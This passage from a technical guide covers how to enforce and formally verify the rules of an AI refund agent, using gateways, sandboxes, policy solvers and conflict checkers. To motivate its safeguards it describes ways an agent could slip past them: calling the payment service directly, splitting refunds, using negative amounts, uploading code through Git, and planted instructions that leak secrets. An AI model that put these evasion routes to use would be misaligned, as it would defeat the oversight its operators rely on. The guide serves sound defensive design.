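The gateway adds the token's other details to the principal as tags. The sample rule permits refunds below $500 if the user name is "refund-agent", so this call goes through.

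R2 also needs a record of the manager's approval. The context in this example contains only what the agent wrote, so the record has to come from somewhere else, such as the token. A token from the start of the conversation would not contain an approval given ten minutes later, so the shop would have to issue a new token. The new token must also name the customer and the amount, and R2 must compare them with the arguments of the call. Otherwise the agent could use an approval for one customer to pay another.

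AWS states that the gateway's protection covers the tool traffic routed through it. If the agent's program also holds the password for the payment service, it can issue a refund without going through the gateway. The shop should therefore store that password only at the gateway and block every other connection from the agent to the payment service.

### The OpenShell sandbox

NVIDIA's *OpenShell* applies the same limits to everything the agent runs, including any script the agent writes and any program that script starts. Each sandbox has a supervisor that checks its network requests. The gateway's main job is to manage multiple sandboxes and their policies. OpenShell also includes a policy prover, which *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) presents as a way to reason about changes in permissions.

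NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains how the parts work together. The kernel, the core of the operating system, restricts which files programs in the sandbox can read or change. These programs have no direct connection to the outside and must send each network request to the supervisor, which checks the request's destination and which program sent it. The supervisor identifies the program by a digital fingerprint of its file, so the agent cannot gain access by replacing an approved program with another of the same name.

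The supervisor also protects passwords and access keys. The agent receives only a placeholder, and the supervisor substitutes the real key after the request passes its checks. Red Hat contrasts this kind of arrangement with a weaker one, in which a company sandboxes only the code the agent writes, while the agent's own program runs outside it with full access to the keys.

By default, the supervisor checks the destination of a web request and allows any type of request to a permitted destination. An operator can add rules for the type of request and the address within the service. These rules could block all refunds, but they could not apply the $250 threshold in R2 if the amount is in the body of the request, which they do not check.

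A sandbox also relies on the kernel. Red Hat (2026) describes a kernel flaw published that year that let an ordinary program corrupt memory it shares with others. A 732-byte Python script could exploit it every time. Red Hat then describes attacks in which hidden instructions tricked software-development agents into leaking secrets, and concludes that no single kind of sandbox protects against both.

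The shop's agent has four tools and cannot run code, so a gateway is the right place for its rules. If the agent later gets a command line, the shop should add a sandbox that lets it connect only to the gateway. The sandbox would block other routes to the payment service, and the gateway would still check the amounts.

### When the monitor or its data fails

A monitor that works correctly may still block nothing because of its settings. AgentCore's LOG_ONLY mode records each decision without enforcing it. OpenShell's rules for individual web requests start in a similar "audit" mode, in which the supervisor logs a violation but forwards the request. Both modes are useful for trying out new rules on real traffic, but before launch somebody has to switch on enforcement and send a forbidden request to confirm that it is blocked.

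If the monitor is unreachable, the system can "fail closed", which blocks all actions, or "fail open", which lets them through. An outage of the whole AgentCore Gateway blocks the agent's tool calls if the agent has no other route to its tools. AWS's overview of the policy feature does not specify what happens if the gateway is running but cannot reach its policy engine, so the shop should cause this failure in a test system and request a refund to see whether it goes through.

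According to NVIDIA, if OpenShell's supervisor cannot fetch new settings, it continues with the last ones that worked. The agent can keep working, but a permission that the operator has just withdrawn may remain in force. If the kernel cannot enforce the basic file protections, OpenShell fails closed and refuses to start the sandbox. Extra file restrictions, however, are "best effort" by default, so OpenShell may skip some of them and raise an alert. An operator who depends on these restrictions should select the stricter setting, which prevents the sandbox from starting without them.

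Failing closed suits R2, because a customer can wait for a $300 refund. It doesn't suit R3, which requires the shop to pay within an hour of a safety report. NVIDIA recommends choosing a safer state in advance for each failure, and accepts that stopping everything is not always safest. For R3, staff can issue the refund by hand while the monitor is down.

Cedar also skips R4 if the 30-day total is missing. The proof that validated rules cause no type errors applies only to requests that match the schema, so the monitor should first check every request against the schema. Along with its decision, Cedar lists the rules that failed to evaluate, so the monitor can deny any request where that list includes a prohibition. This second check would also catch the overflow in the original R4.

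A change to the schema can invalidate a proof that was correct when the solver produced it. Cutler and colleagues give an example from software development. One rule that covers two actions, writing to a project and sorting its reports, allows the same requests as two rules with one action each. Suppose a developer then adds a new action to the schema as a subtype of writing. The combined rule covers the new action, but the separate rules do not, even though nobody has edited the rules. These comparisons are fast, so the shop can rerun all its checks whenever a tool changes.

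These checks can miss a change in what a field means. If the payment team renames the "cents" field, the validator will reject the old rules. But if the team keeps the name and starts treating the number as dollars, every check will pass because the field is still a whole number. The agent would then send 300 for a $300 refund, and R1 would treat it as $3.00 and allow it without a manager's approval. The shop should therefore require the policy's owner to review any change in what a tool's arguments mean, and release the new version of the tool together with the updated rules.

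## Checking the rules for conflicts and redundancy

Even if the monitor enforces every rule correctly, the shop may be unable to follow them all. R3 requires a refund within an hour of a safety report, but R2 permits a refund above $250 only with a manager's approval. If the customer paid $400 and no manager responds within the hour, the shop has to break one of them. A solver can find such conflicts before launch. It can also find redundant rules, whose removal would not change what the agent may do. Much of the research on these checks uses SLEEC, the language for care robots and other autonomous systems.

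### The SLEEC language

The name stands for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural". Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, describe how they designed the language with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists. A rule has the form "when trigger then response". The trigger is an event, sometimes with a condition on measures, and the response requires an event or forbids one. Their main example is a firefighting drone, which has to warn people that it is filming them:

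```
when CameraStart and personNearby
then SoundAlarm within 2 seconds
otherwise GoHome
```

The word "within" sets a deadline, and "otherwise" gives a fallback if the drone misses it, perhaps because its loudspeaker is broken. A response that forbids an event also needs a time limit, such as "not GoHome within 5 minutes", or it will disable the event permanently.

Exceptions start with "unless" and can have their own response. This alternative rule has two of them:

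```
when CameraStart then SoundAlarm
unless personNearby then GoHome
unless temperature > 35
```

Under this rule, the drone flies home if somebody is nearby, because a loud alarm would bother them. Above 35°C, the rule requires nothing, because the heat suggests a fire, and filming the fire matters more than a bystander's privacy.

R3 is easy to write in SLEEC:

```
when SafetyReport then Refund within 60 minutes
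```

R1 and R2 are harder to express in SLEEC, because its rules can require or forbid events but not permit them. Default deny bans every refund that neither rule permits, and the drafter has to write that ban explicitly.

### Three kinds of defect

To define a conflict exactly, we can describe a possible history as a series of moments, each with a time, the events that happen and the values of all measures. A set of rules accepts a history if the history breaks none of them. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, use this idea to define three defects:

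- A rule has a **vacuous conflict** if no accepted history triggers it. Whenever its trigger occurs, the system ends up breaking some rule.
- A rule has a **situational conflict** if some history triggers it without having broken any rule so far, but every possible continuation breaks one.
- A rule is **redundant** if the remaining rules accept exactly the same histories without it.

In a situational conflict, the description of the situation may include future facts, such as whether a manager will approve a refund, but not the system's own future actions, because the question is whether any action would avoid a breach.

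R3 has a situational conflict, since the shop can usually pay on time. If the shop added a rule requiring a full refund within an hour for unsafe items that cost more than $1,000, that rule would have a vacuous conflict with R4, which caps refunds at $1,000 in 30 days and which nobody can waive.

Some conflicts depend on timing. In one of Feng's examples, a care robot must open the curtains within 40 minutes of a call for support, but may not open them for 30 minutes after a user's request. If the request comes ten minutes after the call and the curtains are still closed, the ban lasts until the deadline, so the robot cannot follow both rules. If the request comes five minutes after the call, the robot has the last five minutes before the deadline to open them.

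### From a question to a query

Feng and colleagues call their method N-Check, and the tool that carries it out is LEGOS-SLEEC. It translates the rules into first-order logic, in which a formula can state that something holds for every object or that an object exists. Leaving out the amount, R3 becomes:

∀ report *x* ∃ refund *y*: time(*x*) ≤ time(*y*) ≤ time(*x*) + 60

In words, for every safety report there is a refund at most 60 minutes later. The tool then builds a different formula for each kind of defect:

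| Defect in rule *r* | Formula for the solver | Result that proves the defect |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | The history satisfies every rule and triggers *r* | Unsatisfiable |
| Redundancy | The history satisfies every other rule and breaks *r* | Unsatisfiable |
| Situational conflict | The history has broken no rule so far and triggers *r*, but another duty blocks the response | Satisfiable |

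A formula is unsatisfiable if no history fits it, whatever the history's length and the values of the measures. This is the definition of a vacuous conflict. For redundancy, it means that nobody can break *r* without also breaking another rule, so *r* excludes nothing that the other rules allow.

A situational conflict is harder to express, because the solver would have to find a history and then show that all of its continuations fail. N-Check looks instead for a history in which another duty blocks the response. In the curtain example, the ban on opening the curtains covers all the time left before the deadline, and the rules offer no alternative to either duty. Every history that N-Check finds in this way leads to a real conflict, but the method misses some conflicts that arise only through later events. Suppose the shop added these rules to R3:

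- The agent may not issue a refund in the first 30 minutes after a safety report.
- The agent must open a fraud check within 30 minutes of the report.
- Once a fraud check opens, the agent may not issue a refund for 60 minutes.

The first rule leaves only the second half of the hour for the refund, and the fraud check, whenever it opens, blocks the refund during that half. A breach is therefore certain once the report is made. N-Check would not detect this then, because the fraud check has not opened yet.

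### Showing the author what is wrong

The people who wrote the rules need to know which words to change. When a formula is unsatisfiable, the solver produces a proof, and each step of the proof lists the earlier steps it relies on. LEGOS-SLEEC follows these links back from the final contradiction and highlights only the parts of the rules that the proof uses.

For example, one rule requires the care robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, unless the user is undressed. With the same exception, a second rule requires it to signal at once that it will open them, and a third requires it to open them within 20 minutes of the signal. LEGOS-SLEEC reports that the first rule is redundant and shows the other two as the reason. If the third rule allowed 40 minutes instead of 20, the first would no longer be redundant.

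For a situational conflict, the tool shows the author an example history with the time of each event, the values of the measures and the blocked response. It then adds this history to the rules as a set of facts and runs the solver again. The combination is unsatisfiable, and the proof shows which rules conflict.

### R3 against R2, by hand

Take a customer who paid $400 for a charger that melted. Let *k* be the number of minutes between the safety report and the refund, *a* the amount of the refund, *p* the price paid, *v* whether the customer is verified and *m* whether a manager's approval is in place when the agent requests the refund. If R3 requires a single refund of the full price, the solver receives:

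1. R3: 0 ≤ *k* ≤ 60 and *a* = *p*
2. R1, R2 and default deny: (*a* ≤ 250 and *v*) or (*a* > 250 and *m*)
3. The situation: *p* = 400, and *m* is false at every minute from 0 to 60

Lines 1 and 3 give *a* = 400, so the first half of line 2 is false. The second half requires an approval at minute *k*, but there is none during the hour, so no value of *k* works and the formula is unsatisfiable. If a manager approved the refund at minute 45, any *k* from 45 to 60 would work.

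R3 also conflicts with other rules:

| Situation during the hour after the report | What blocks the refund |
|---|---|
| The item cost $180, but the customer never enters the identity code | R1 does not apply, so default deny blocks it |
| The item cost $600, and no manager approves | R6, and also default deny because R2 does not apply |
| The item cost $400 and a manager approves, but the customer received $700 last week | R4 |

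A fix that only gets managers to respond faster would leave the first and third of these conflicts in place.

### R6 given R2, by hand

R6 forbids a refund above $500 without a manager's approval. To check whether it is redundant, we ask the solver for a refund that the other rules allow and R6 forbids. With *t* for the customer's 30-day total, the formula is:

[(*a* ≤ 250 and *v*) or (*a* > 250 and *m*)] and *t* + *a* ≤ 1,000 and *a* > 500 and not *m*

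The first option in the square brackets is false because *a* is above 500, and the second is false because *m* is false. No refund satisfies the formula, so R6 is redundant. The proof does not use R4, so it would still hold if the shop raised the $1,000 limit.

The shop may still want to keep R6, because a redundant prohibition can protect against future mistakes. If somebody later adds a permission for refunds of up to $800 to long-standing customers, R6 will still block those above $500 that have no approval. The drawback is that the policy mentions managers' approval in two places, and somebody may update one and forget the other.

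The result is also a reason to ask the policy's owner whether the formal version of R6 is right, since there is little point in requiring approval above $500 when R2 already requires it above $250. Management may have wanted a more senior manager to approve the larger refunds, in which case the formal version is wrong. If the owner confirms that it is right, the shop can keep R6 and record why.

### How well the tools work

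Feng and colleagues tested N-Check on nine case studies, including a home-care robot, an emergency-department triage system and a system that monitors drivers' attention. Teams of two to five people wrote 15 to 39 rules for each case study, 233 in total, and reviewed them by hand before using the tool. The eight people involved were an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers.

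LEGOS-SLEEC then found 20 situational conflicts, eight redundant rules and no vacuous conflicts. On a laptop, it checked each case study for these and other defects in less than a minute. Each conflict involved two or three rules and arose only for particular values of two or three measures, which helps explain why the manual reviews had missed it. The people who wrote the rules judged all 28 findings genuine and said none of the redundancies was intentional.

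These judges were co-authors of the study but had not worked on the method. Their judgement matters more for whether a conflict is worth fixing than for whether it exists, which follows from the logic. The number of situational conflicts the tool missed is more uncertain, because nobody had a complete list to compare with its findings.

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes an improved version of the tool. The original listed the value of every measure at every moment, although most were irrelevant to the conflict. The new version shows only the measures that appear in the conditions of the conflicting rules, which removed more than 80% of the values. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer each resolved one conflict with the old version and another with the new one. All four were 23% to 60% faster with the new version. This is weak evidence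 because only four people took part, the conflicts differed, and the new version also had auto-completion, which saved typing.

SLEECVAL, an earlier tool described in *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents* (Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues, 2023), checks rules two at a time. It translates each pair into a process algebra, a notation for systems whose parts interact, and looks for a deadlock, a state in which nothing more can happen. In the paper's example, one rule requires a robot to open the curtains within three seconds of a request, and another forbids opening them if the user is undressed. If the user is undressed, the rules deadlock after three seconds, because the first allows no more time to pass until the curtains open and the second prevents the robot from opening them.

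SLEECVAL found four conflicting pairs and two redundant pairs among nine rules for a dressing robot in under 30 seconds. Among seven rules for a firefighting drone, it found one conflict and seven redundancies in under 70 seconds. Doubling the number of rules roughly quadruples the number of pairs, and its developers expected 100 to 200 rules to take up to tens of minutes. A more serious limitation is that checking pairs misses defects that involve three rules, such as the curtain rule that is redundant only because of two others.

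Eight people who tried SLEECVAL found the language intuitive but wanted clearer explanations of its counterexamples. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) adds a language model to explain the counterexamples and help with possible fixes. The model's explanation may be wrong even when the conflict is real, so rule writers should check it against the rules.

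Troquard and colleagues studied SLEEC rules without deadlines and proved that deciding whether a given duty follows from them is coNP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the number of rules grows. The problem is easy if every condition requires some fact to be false and every duty is a positive action, as in "if the customer is not verified, ask for a code". The hard cases seem to be rare in practice, since LEGOS-SLEEC handled 39 rules with deadlines in half a minute.

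### Ways to resolve a conflict

In their work on drafting with language models, Feng and colleagues recommend resolving vacuous conflicts first, then situational conflicts and finally redundancies. A vacuous conflict produces situational conflicts and can also produce false redundancies, so fixing it may remove several findings. If the other rules accept no history with a certain trigger, any rule with that trigger counts as redundant, because no accepted history could break it.

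Adding an exception can resolve a conflict. In an example from Kolyakov and colleagues, one rule requires a home-care robot to call the emergency services when a smoke alarm goes off, while another blocks the call because a person on the floor has not agreed to it. An exception for smoke alarms would settle this case. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) revises a similar rule about calls after a fall, because an unresponsive person cannot give assent.

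Exceptions are precise, and a solver can check them, but they are easy to get wrong when time is involved. To resolve the conflict over the $400 refund, a drafter might write:

```
when SafetyReport then Refund within 60 minutes
unless (price > 250 and not approved)
```

SLEEC evaluates this condition when the report arrives, before any manager has had time to approve anything. The exception would therefore cancel the one-hour duty for every item above $250, even if a manager approved the refund five minutes later.

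Another option is to rank the rules. If R3 took priority over R2, the $400 refund would go out without approval. But customers could then avoid approval by claiming that their charger had melted, which the shop's labelling model cannot verify. Ranking rules also requires a value judgement, which a solver cannot make. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the example of a high-risk patient who asks to stop having their vital signs monitored, wants privacy and does not consent to escalation. People have to decide whether the patient's wishes or safety comes first.

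Ranking prohibitions above permissions is simple and avoids a separate decision for each pair of rules. But it can be too broad, because a prohibition overrides every permission, while an exception changes only one rule. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a photo-sharing application whose rule let people view their own photos and any public image file. A developer split the rule into two permissions and a prohibition on viewing private files. The new version looked equivalent, but it stopped people from viewing their own private photos. The fix was to change the prohibition into an exception to the second permission. The ranking doesn't help much with R3 and R2, because it blocks the $400 refund and leaves the duty to pay unfulfilled.

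The remaining option is to escalate the case to a person. SLEEC's "otherwise" suits this well because it takes effect when the deadline passes:

```
when SafetyReport and price > 250
then AskManager within 5 minutes

when SafetyReport then Refund within 60 minutes
otherwise StaffCallCustomer within 15 minutes
```

The first rule makes a timely approval more likely, but it cannot resolve the conflict alone because no rule can guarantee that the manager answers. The fallback in the second rule resolves it. If the refund is late for any reason, including a missing identity code or the $1,000 limit, a member of staff must call the customer, which the shop can always do if somebody is on duty. This is the best solution for the shop, but it weakens R3, which no longer promises every customer a refund within an hour, so the owner has to approve the change.

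Escalation can also deal with conflicts that the earlier checks missed. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) writes conflicts between obligations as invariants, properties that must hold in every state the system can reach. For the shop, an invariant could be that the agent never has a duty to pay a refund that another rule forbids. A program that checked this while the agent was working could alert staff before the deadline.

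### Why Cedar always returns a decision

Cedar denies requests by default and lets prohibitions override permissions, so it returns a decision for every request, even when a permission and a prohibition both apply. The agent can also comply with any Cedar policy by doing nothing, so its rules cannot conflict in the strict sense. But the people who wrote the rules may still have wanted incompatible things, and then one of their rules never takes effect.

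In an AWS example, one rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. The second rule covers every refund that the first permits, so gold customers get no refunds. Cedar returns a clear "deny" each time, and the shop may not notice the mistake until customers complain.

Cedar's analysis tool detects this. It reports four kinds of problem:

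| Finding | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Shadowed permit | Another permission already allows everything this one allows |
| Impossible conditions | No request can satisfy the permission's conditions |
| Forbid overrides | A prohibition blocks everything the permission allows |
| Complete denial | The rules block every request for some type of action |

The gold customers' rule is an example of "forbid overrides". In 2024, AWS was still working on a Lean proof that the translation from Cedar rules to formulas is correct. It has since finished the proof, so a reported problem is a real property of the rules.

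The tool reports a permission only if it has no effect. Suppose the prohibition covered refunds below $99 instead of $500, and amounts were in whole dollars. Gold customers could then get a refund of exactly $99, so the tool would not report "forbid overrides", even though the permission would be almost useless. Reporting every partial overlap would be impractical, because a prohibition such as R4 is meant to block some of the refunds that R1 and R2 permit.

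None of the four findings covers a redundant prohibition such as R6. The shop can still detect it by using the tool to compare the policy with and without R6. The result will be "equivalent", meaning that both versions allow exactly the same requests.

AgentCore can run such checks automatically. According to AWS's *Policy create and update*, it analyses each new rule together with all existing ones, and its strictest mode rejects the new rule if the analysis finds any problem. The shop should use this mode, since a rule with no effect usually means somebody has misunderstood the policy.

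However, Cedar's analysis cannot find the conflict between R3 and R2, because Cedar cannot express obligations such as R3. It would report no problems with the shop's other refund rules, even though they can stop the shop from paying for the melted charger on time. The shop therefore has to check R3 with a tool that handles obligations and deadlines, such as LEGOS-SLEEC, and repeat the check whenever it changes a refund rule.

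## Checking the rules for gaps and excessive permissions

A policy without conflicts can still let the agent do something management never wanted. A solver cannot find such a gap on its own, because nothing in the formula for R2 marks a $300 refund to an unidentified customer as harmful. Someone must first write down what should never happen, or what should always be possible, and the solver can then check the rules against that expectation.

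*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) makes the same point about proofs that AI systems write for ordinary software. It argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes deciding what to prove. At the shop, a drafter can't decide this alone, because finance knows which frauds have cost money and the support staff know which refunds customers must be able to get.

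### Four kinds of expectation

| Expectation | What the solver looks for | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| An unwanted behaviour is impossible | A request that the rules allow and that fits the description of the behaviour | None exists |
| A useful behaviour is possible | A request that the rules allow and that fits the description | One exists |
| The policy stays within an outer boundary | A request that the policy allows and the boundary forbids | None exists |
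| A new version changes only what its author intended | A request that one version allows and the other denies | None exists, or only intended changes |

Researchers who work on SLEEC rules call a policy insufficient if it fails to prevent an unwanted behaviour, and over-restrictive if it rules out a useful one. Their tool LEGOS-SLEEC checks for both. A company needs both checks, because a policy that denies every request prevents every unwanted behaviour. If the shop lists only unwanted behaviours, it will tighten the rules after each finding and may not notice when honest customers stop getting refunds.

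A check that a behaviour is possible needs only one example to pass, so it can be too weak. If a mistake in R1 allowed only refunds of exactly $100, the solver would still find one and the check would pass. A stronger expectation is that the rules allow every refund of up to $250 to a verified customer. To test this, we have the solver search for one that the rules deny. It finds a $250 refund to a customer who has already received $900 this month, which R4 is meant to block. The drafter then adds "within the monthly limit" to the expectation, and the solver finds no further cases.

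### Comparing a policy with a boundary

Let *N*(*q*) mean that the new policy allows request *q*, and *B*(*q*) that the boundary allows it. The containment query is:

∃*q*: *N*(*q*) ∧ ¬*B*(*q*)

The solver checks whether the new policy allows any request that the boundary forbids. If it proves that no such request exists, the policy lies entirely within the boundary.

Suppose the shop's finance director sets a boundary that the support department may not change. No refund may exceed $1,000, and every refund needs an identity check or a manager's approval. With *a* for the amount, *v* for a verified customer, *m* for a manager's approval and *t* for the customer's 30-day total, the query for refunds is:

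[(*a* ≤ 250 ∧ *v*) ∨ (*a* > 250 ∧ *m*)] ∧ *t* + *a* ≤ 1,000 ∧ (*a* ≤ 500 ∨ *m*) ∧ ¬[*a* ≤ 1,000 ∧ (*v* ∨ *m*)]

The first bracket already guarantees *v* or *m*, so a refund can cross the boundary only if *a* is above 1,000. R4 doesn't rule this out, and the solver returns the example *a* = 1,200, *t* = −200 and *m* = true. The solver treats the 30-day total as an arbitrary number, and a negative total allows a larger refund. Once the drafter adds the assumption *t* ≥ 0, the solver proves that no refund crosses the boundary, but somebody still has to make sure that the assumption is true.

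The boundary becomes useful when the rules change. Suppose the shop recalls a lamp, and the support department adds a permission for refunds of up to $800 on recalled items. The solver now finds that the rules permit a $100 refund for a recalled lamp with no identity check or approval. The new rule looks reasonable on its own, and the department probably assumed that R1 would still require the identity check. But R1 is a permission, so it cannot restrict refunds that another rule permits.

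Cloud customers already use boundaries of this sort in IAM Access Analyzer, an AWS service that reports who can reach a company's cloud resources. The company chooses an account or a whole organisation as its "zone of trust", and the service treats access from inside it as trusted. The service analyses the access policies when the company switches it on and periodically after that.

A company can also enforce the boundary directly. In Cedar, the finance director's limits could be two prohibitions, which would override any permission the support department wrote. Tether has a "require" clause. If one policy requires another, an action needs the approval of both, and Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean that no other rule can get around the requirement. But with enforcement alone, whoever wrote the recall rule would learn of the mistake from customers whose refunds the monitor had blocked.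 The shop should both check the rules and enforce the boundary, so that the rule's writer sees the problem before launch and the monitor catches anything the check missed.

### Comparing two versions

To compare a new version, *N*, with an old one, *O*, the solver runs the containment query in both directions. A solution to *N*(*q*) ∧ ¬*O*(*q*) is a request that only the new version allows, and a solution to *O*(*q*) ∧ ¬*N*(*q*) is one that only the old version allows. If neither query has a solution, the versions are equivalent.

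Using a solver to compare the new rules with the old version is convenient because nobody has to write a new expectation. However, the comparison only reveals changes, so it will miss a harmful refund that both versions allow.

### A refund without an identity check

The policy's owner expects that every refund follows an identity check. To test this, the solver looks for a refund that the rules allow although *v* is false:

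[(*a* ≤ 250 ∧ *v*) ∨ (*a* > 250 ∧ *m*)] ∧ *t* + *a* ≤ 1,000 ∧ (*a* ≤ 500 ∨ *m*) ∧ ¬*v*

It returns *a* = 300, *m* = true, *v* = false and *t* = 0. R2 permits a $300 refund once a manager has approved it, and the policy doesn't require the agent to find out who it is dealing with.

This matches the approved reading of R2, so the owner has to judge whether it is a gap. A manager who approves a refund sees the order and the amount but not the person typing in the chat window, so the owner decides that the agent must also verify the customer. R2 becomes "allow if *a* > 250 and *m* and *v*".

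When the solver runs the query again, it finds no solution, because both permissions require *v*, which contradicts ¬*v*. The drafter could instead have left R2 alone and added a prohibition on refunds to unverified customers. The result would be the same today, and the prohibition would also stop a later permission, such as the recall rule, from reopening the gap. But it would be another rule to maintain, and the finance director's boundary already covers part of this risk, so the shop changes R2.

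### Three small refunds

The owner also expects no order to receive more than $250 in total refunds without approval. The solver finds no violation within a single request, because R1 covers refunds only up to $250 and R2 requires approval above that amount.

But the agent can make several refunds. Suppose a verified customer bought a $600 television and complains about the picture, then the sound, then the remote control, and the agent refunds $200 each time. R1 permits each refund, and R4 does not apply because the total stays below $1,000. The customer gets the full price back without a manager seeing the case.

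To find this, the solver needs a copy of the rules for each refund. Write *A*(*a*, *t*) for "the rules allow an unapproved refund of *a* to a verified customer whose 30-day total is *t*". For three refunds on one order, starting from a total of zero, the query is:

*A*(*a*₁, 0) ∧ *A*(*a*₂, *a*₁) ∧ *A*(*a*₃, *a*₁ + *a*₂) ∧ *a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ > 250

The values 200, 200 and 200 satisfy it. Two refunds would have been enough here, but a search with a fixed number of steps can stop too early. If the owner's limit were $600, a search over two refunds, which add up to at most $500, would find no violation, even though three refunds of $250 would break the limit.

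The obvious fix is to apply R1's limit to the order's total refunds. Let *u* be the amount that the agent or staff have already refunded on the order, as recorded by the payment service. R1 becomes "allow if *u* + *a* ≤ 250 and *v*". This closes the gap but creates a new problem. Suppose the customer has received $200 and a manager approves another $100. R1 no longer applies because the total would be $300, and R2 doesn't apply because the new refund is not above $250. Default deny therefore blocks the refund despite the manager's approval.

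The shop finds this mistake only if it also checks that the rules allow useful behaviour, in this case that a manager can approve any refund within the monthly limit to a verified customer. The solver returns *u* = 200 and *a* = 100 as a refund that the rules wrongly deny. The drafter therefore also changes R2 to apply whenever *u* + *a* is above 250.

The original query needed one copy of the rules for each refund, but the repaired policy needs only one query for a sequence of any length. The solver looks for an unapproved refund that takes the order's total above $250:

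[(*u* + *a* ≤ 250 ∧ *v*) ∨ (*u* + *a* > 250 ∧ *v* ∧ *m*)] ∧ ¬*m* ∧ *u* + *a* > 250

There is no solution, however many refunds came before, because *u* already summarises them.

That summary must be reliable. If *u* could be negative, R1 would allow a $450 refund without approval to a customer whose total stood at −$200. To check whether the agent could cause this, the solver searches for an allowed refund that takes *u* from zero or above to below zero. It finds *a* = −200, which is allowed because R1 has an upper limit but no lower one, and Cedar's whole numbers can be negative. The payment service would probably reject a refund of −$200, but the rules should not depend on that, so the drafter adds *a* > 0 to both permissions. This also supports the earlier assumption that *t* is never negative, though the payment service must ensure that corrections by staff don't push either total below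 zero.

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Allow a refund if *a* ≤ 250 and *v* | Allow a refund if *a* > 0, *u* + *a* ≤ 250 and *v* |
| R2 | Allow a refund if *a* > 250 and *m* | Allow a refund if *a* > 0, *u* + *a* > 250, *v* and *m* |

The refund request must now name the order. The agent fills in that field, so the payment service must confirm that the order belongs to the customer and refuse to refund more than the order's price. Otherwise the agent could evade the limit by booking the third refund to a different order. As with R4, the service must also reserve each amount as it reads the total.

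Finally, the drafter compares the old and new versions. The new rules allow nothing that the old ones denied. In the other direction, the solver finds three groups of refunds that only the old rules allowed:

- approved refunds above $250 to unverified customers
- unapproved refunds of up to $250 that take an order's total above $250
- refunds of zero or less.

A solver normally returns one example at a time, so the drafter has to exclude each group before searching for the next. The owner intended all three changes, but they also affect R3. If a $400 charger melts and a manager approves the refund, the shop can no longer pay until the customer enters an identity code. The fallback from the conflict check, a phone call from staff, covers this case, but the drafter should still rerun that check.

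### OpenShell's prover

OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox software, includes a tool called the Policy Prover. NVIDIA says the tool uses formal logic to check whether an agent's access to files, programs and networks stays within limits set by the operator. The check includes access gained through connected services, which an operator may miss when reading only the sandbox rules.

Excessive access can also come from two rules that look harmless separately. Suppose one rule lets an agent's scripts read from a code-hosting service but not change anything there. Another lets Git, the standard program for sharing code, connect to the same service without any check on the type of request. The agent can then use Git to upload changes. The prover uses the solver Z3 to look for such bypasses, for ways data could leave the sandbox, and for chains in which one permitted program gives the agent access to another.

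NVIDIA limits its claim to "modeled permissions". If the model of Git did not include uploading, the solver would find no bypass. The prover's results therefore depend on how completely somebody has described what each program can do.

### Google's verifier for CEL

CEL, Google's small language for writing conditions, gained a verifier in August 2026. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents it mainly as a check on policies that AI agents write or rewrite, because an agent may produce a rule that passes the existing tests but fails on other inputs. The verifier also uses Z3 and can answer three types of question.

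One is whether two expressions are equivalent. In Google's example, a rule allows traffic through ports 80 and 443, but only in production. Somebody shortens it to:

```
is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443
```

CEL applies "and" before "or", so the production condition now covers only port 80. The verifier returns a counterexample with traffic on port 443 outside production.

A verifier can also check whether a condition is true for every input, which helps find cases that the rules fail to address. For example, if an engineer assumes that every port number is either at most 80 or above 1024, the verifier returns port 81 as a counterexample.

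The verifier can also check invariants. The policy author lists assumptions and an assertion that must hold whenever those assumptions are true. Google's example is a policy for starting programs on a company's servers. The assumptions are that the request has no approval and does not come from an administrator, and the assertion is that the policy refuses it. The verifier finds a violation because the policy's opening condition allows any program with special privileges into production, even without approval. For the shop's first gap, the assumption would be that the customer is unverified, and the assertion would be that the policy denies the refund.

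Google states that every violation the verifier reports is a real, reproducible bug. To ensure this, the verifier reports "Inconclusive" when a possible problem depends on a custom function it has no definition for. It also examines nested data, such as lists within lists, only to a depth the user can adjust. Google demonstrates this on short examples and doesn't report how often checks of real policies end without a result. The shop's refund rules use only comparisons and addition, so they should be easy to check.

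### Tether's proofs about sequences

The repair to R1 worked because one number, *u*, summarised the history. Tether, which labels data and updates the labels as an agent works, applies the same idea to the movement of information. Its author writes a query with three parts: the policy, the starting state and a description of a bad state. Sistla and colleagues then try to prove:

∀*s*: ¬Bad(state after *s*)

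Here *s* is any finite sequence of actions, and the monitor skips those that the policy denies. The proof can cover one particular starting set of labels, or every starting state that meets a stated assumption. The second is a stronger result, because it still applies when the company adds files or changes their labels.

Take their invariant that secret data never enters the agent's context. The bad state is one in which *T*, the label for everything the agent has read, is above Sensitive, the second-highest confidentiality level. The proof uses induction, which means showing that the starting state is safe and that no single step can lead from a safe state to a bad one:

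1. At the start, *T* is at most Sensitive, by assumption.
2. Only two of Tether's 11 kinds of action can raise *T*: reading a resource and receiving data from the network.
3. The policy denies both if the data has a label above Sensitive, so after an allowed action *T* is still at most Sensitive.
4. Every other action leaves *T* unchanged.

No single step can lead to the bad state, so no sequence of steps can, whatever its length. A search limited to a fixed number of actions could not establish this.

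Sistla and colleagues proved seven such invariants for the policy in their experiments, which has 24 rules plus lists of permitted addresses and exempt files. Another of the invariants is that the agent can never gain administrator privileges after it has read sensitive or untrusted data. The invariants are much shorter than the policy, so a reviewer can judge more easily whether they express what the company wants. The researchers revised the rules with the help of a language model and checked each draft against the same invariants, so a change that reduced false alarms could not weaken one of these protections unnoticed.

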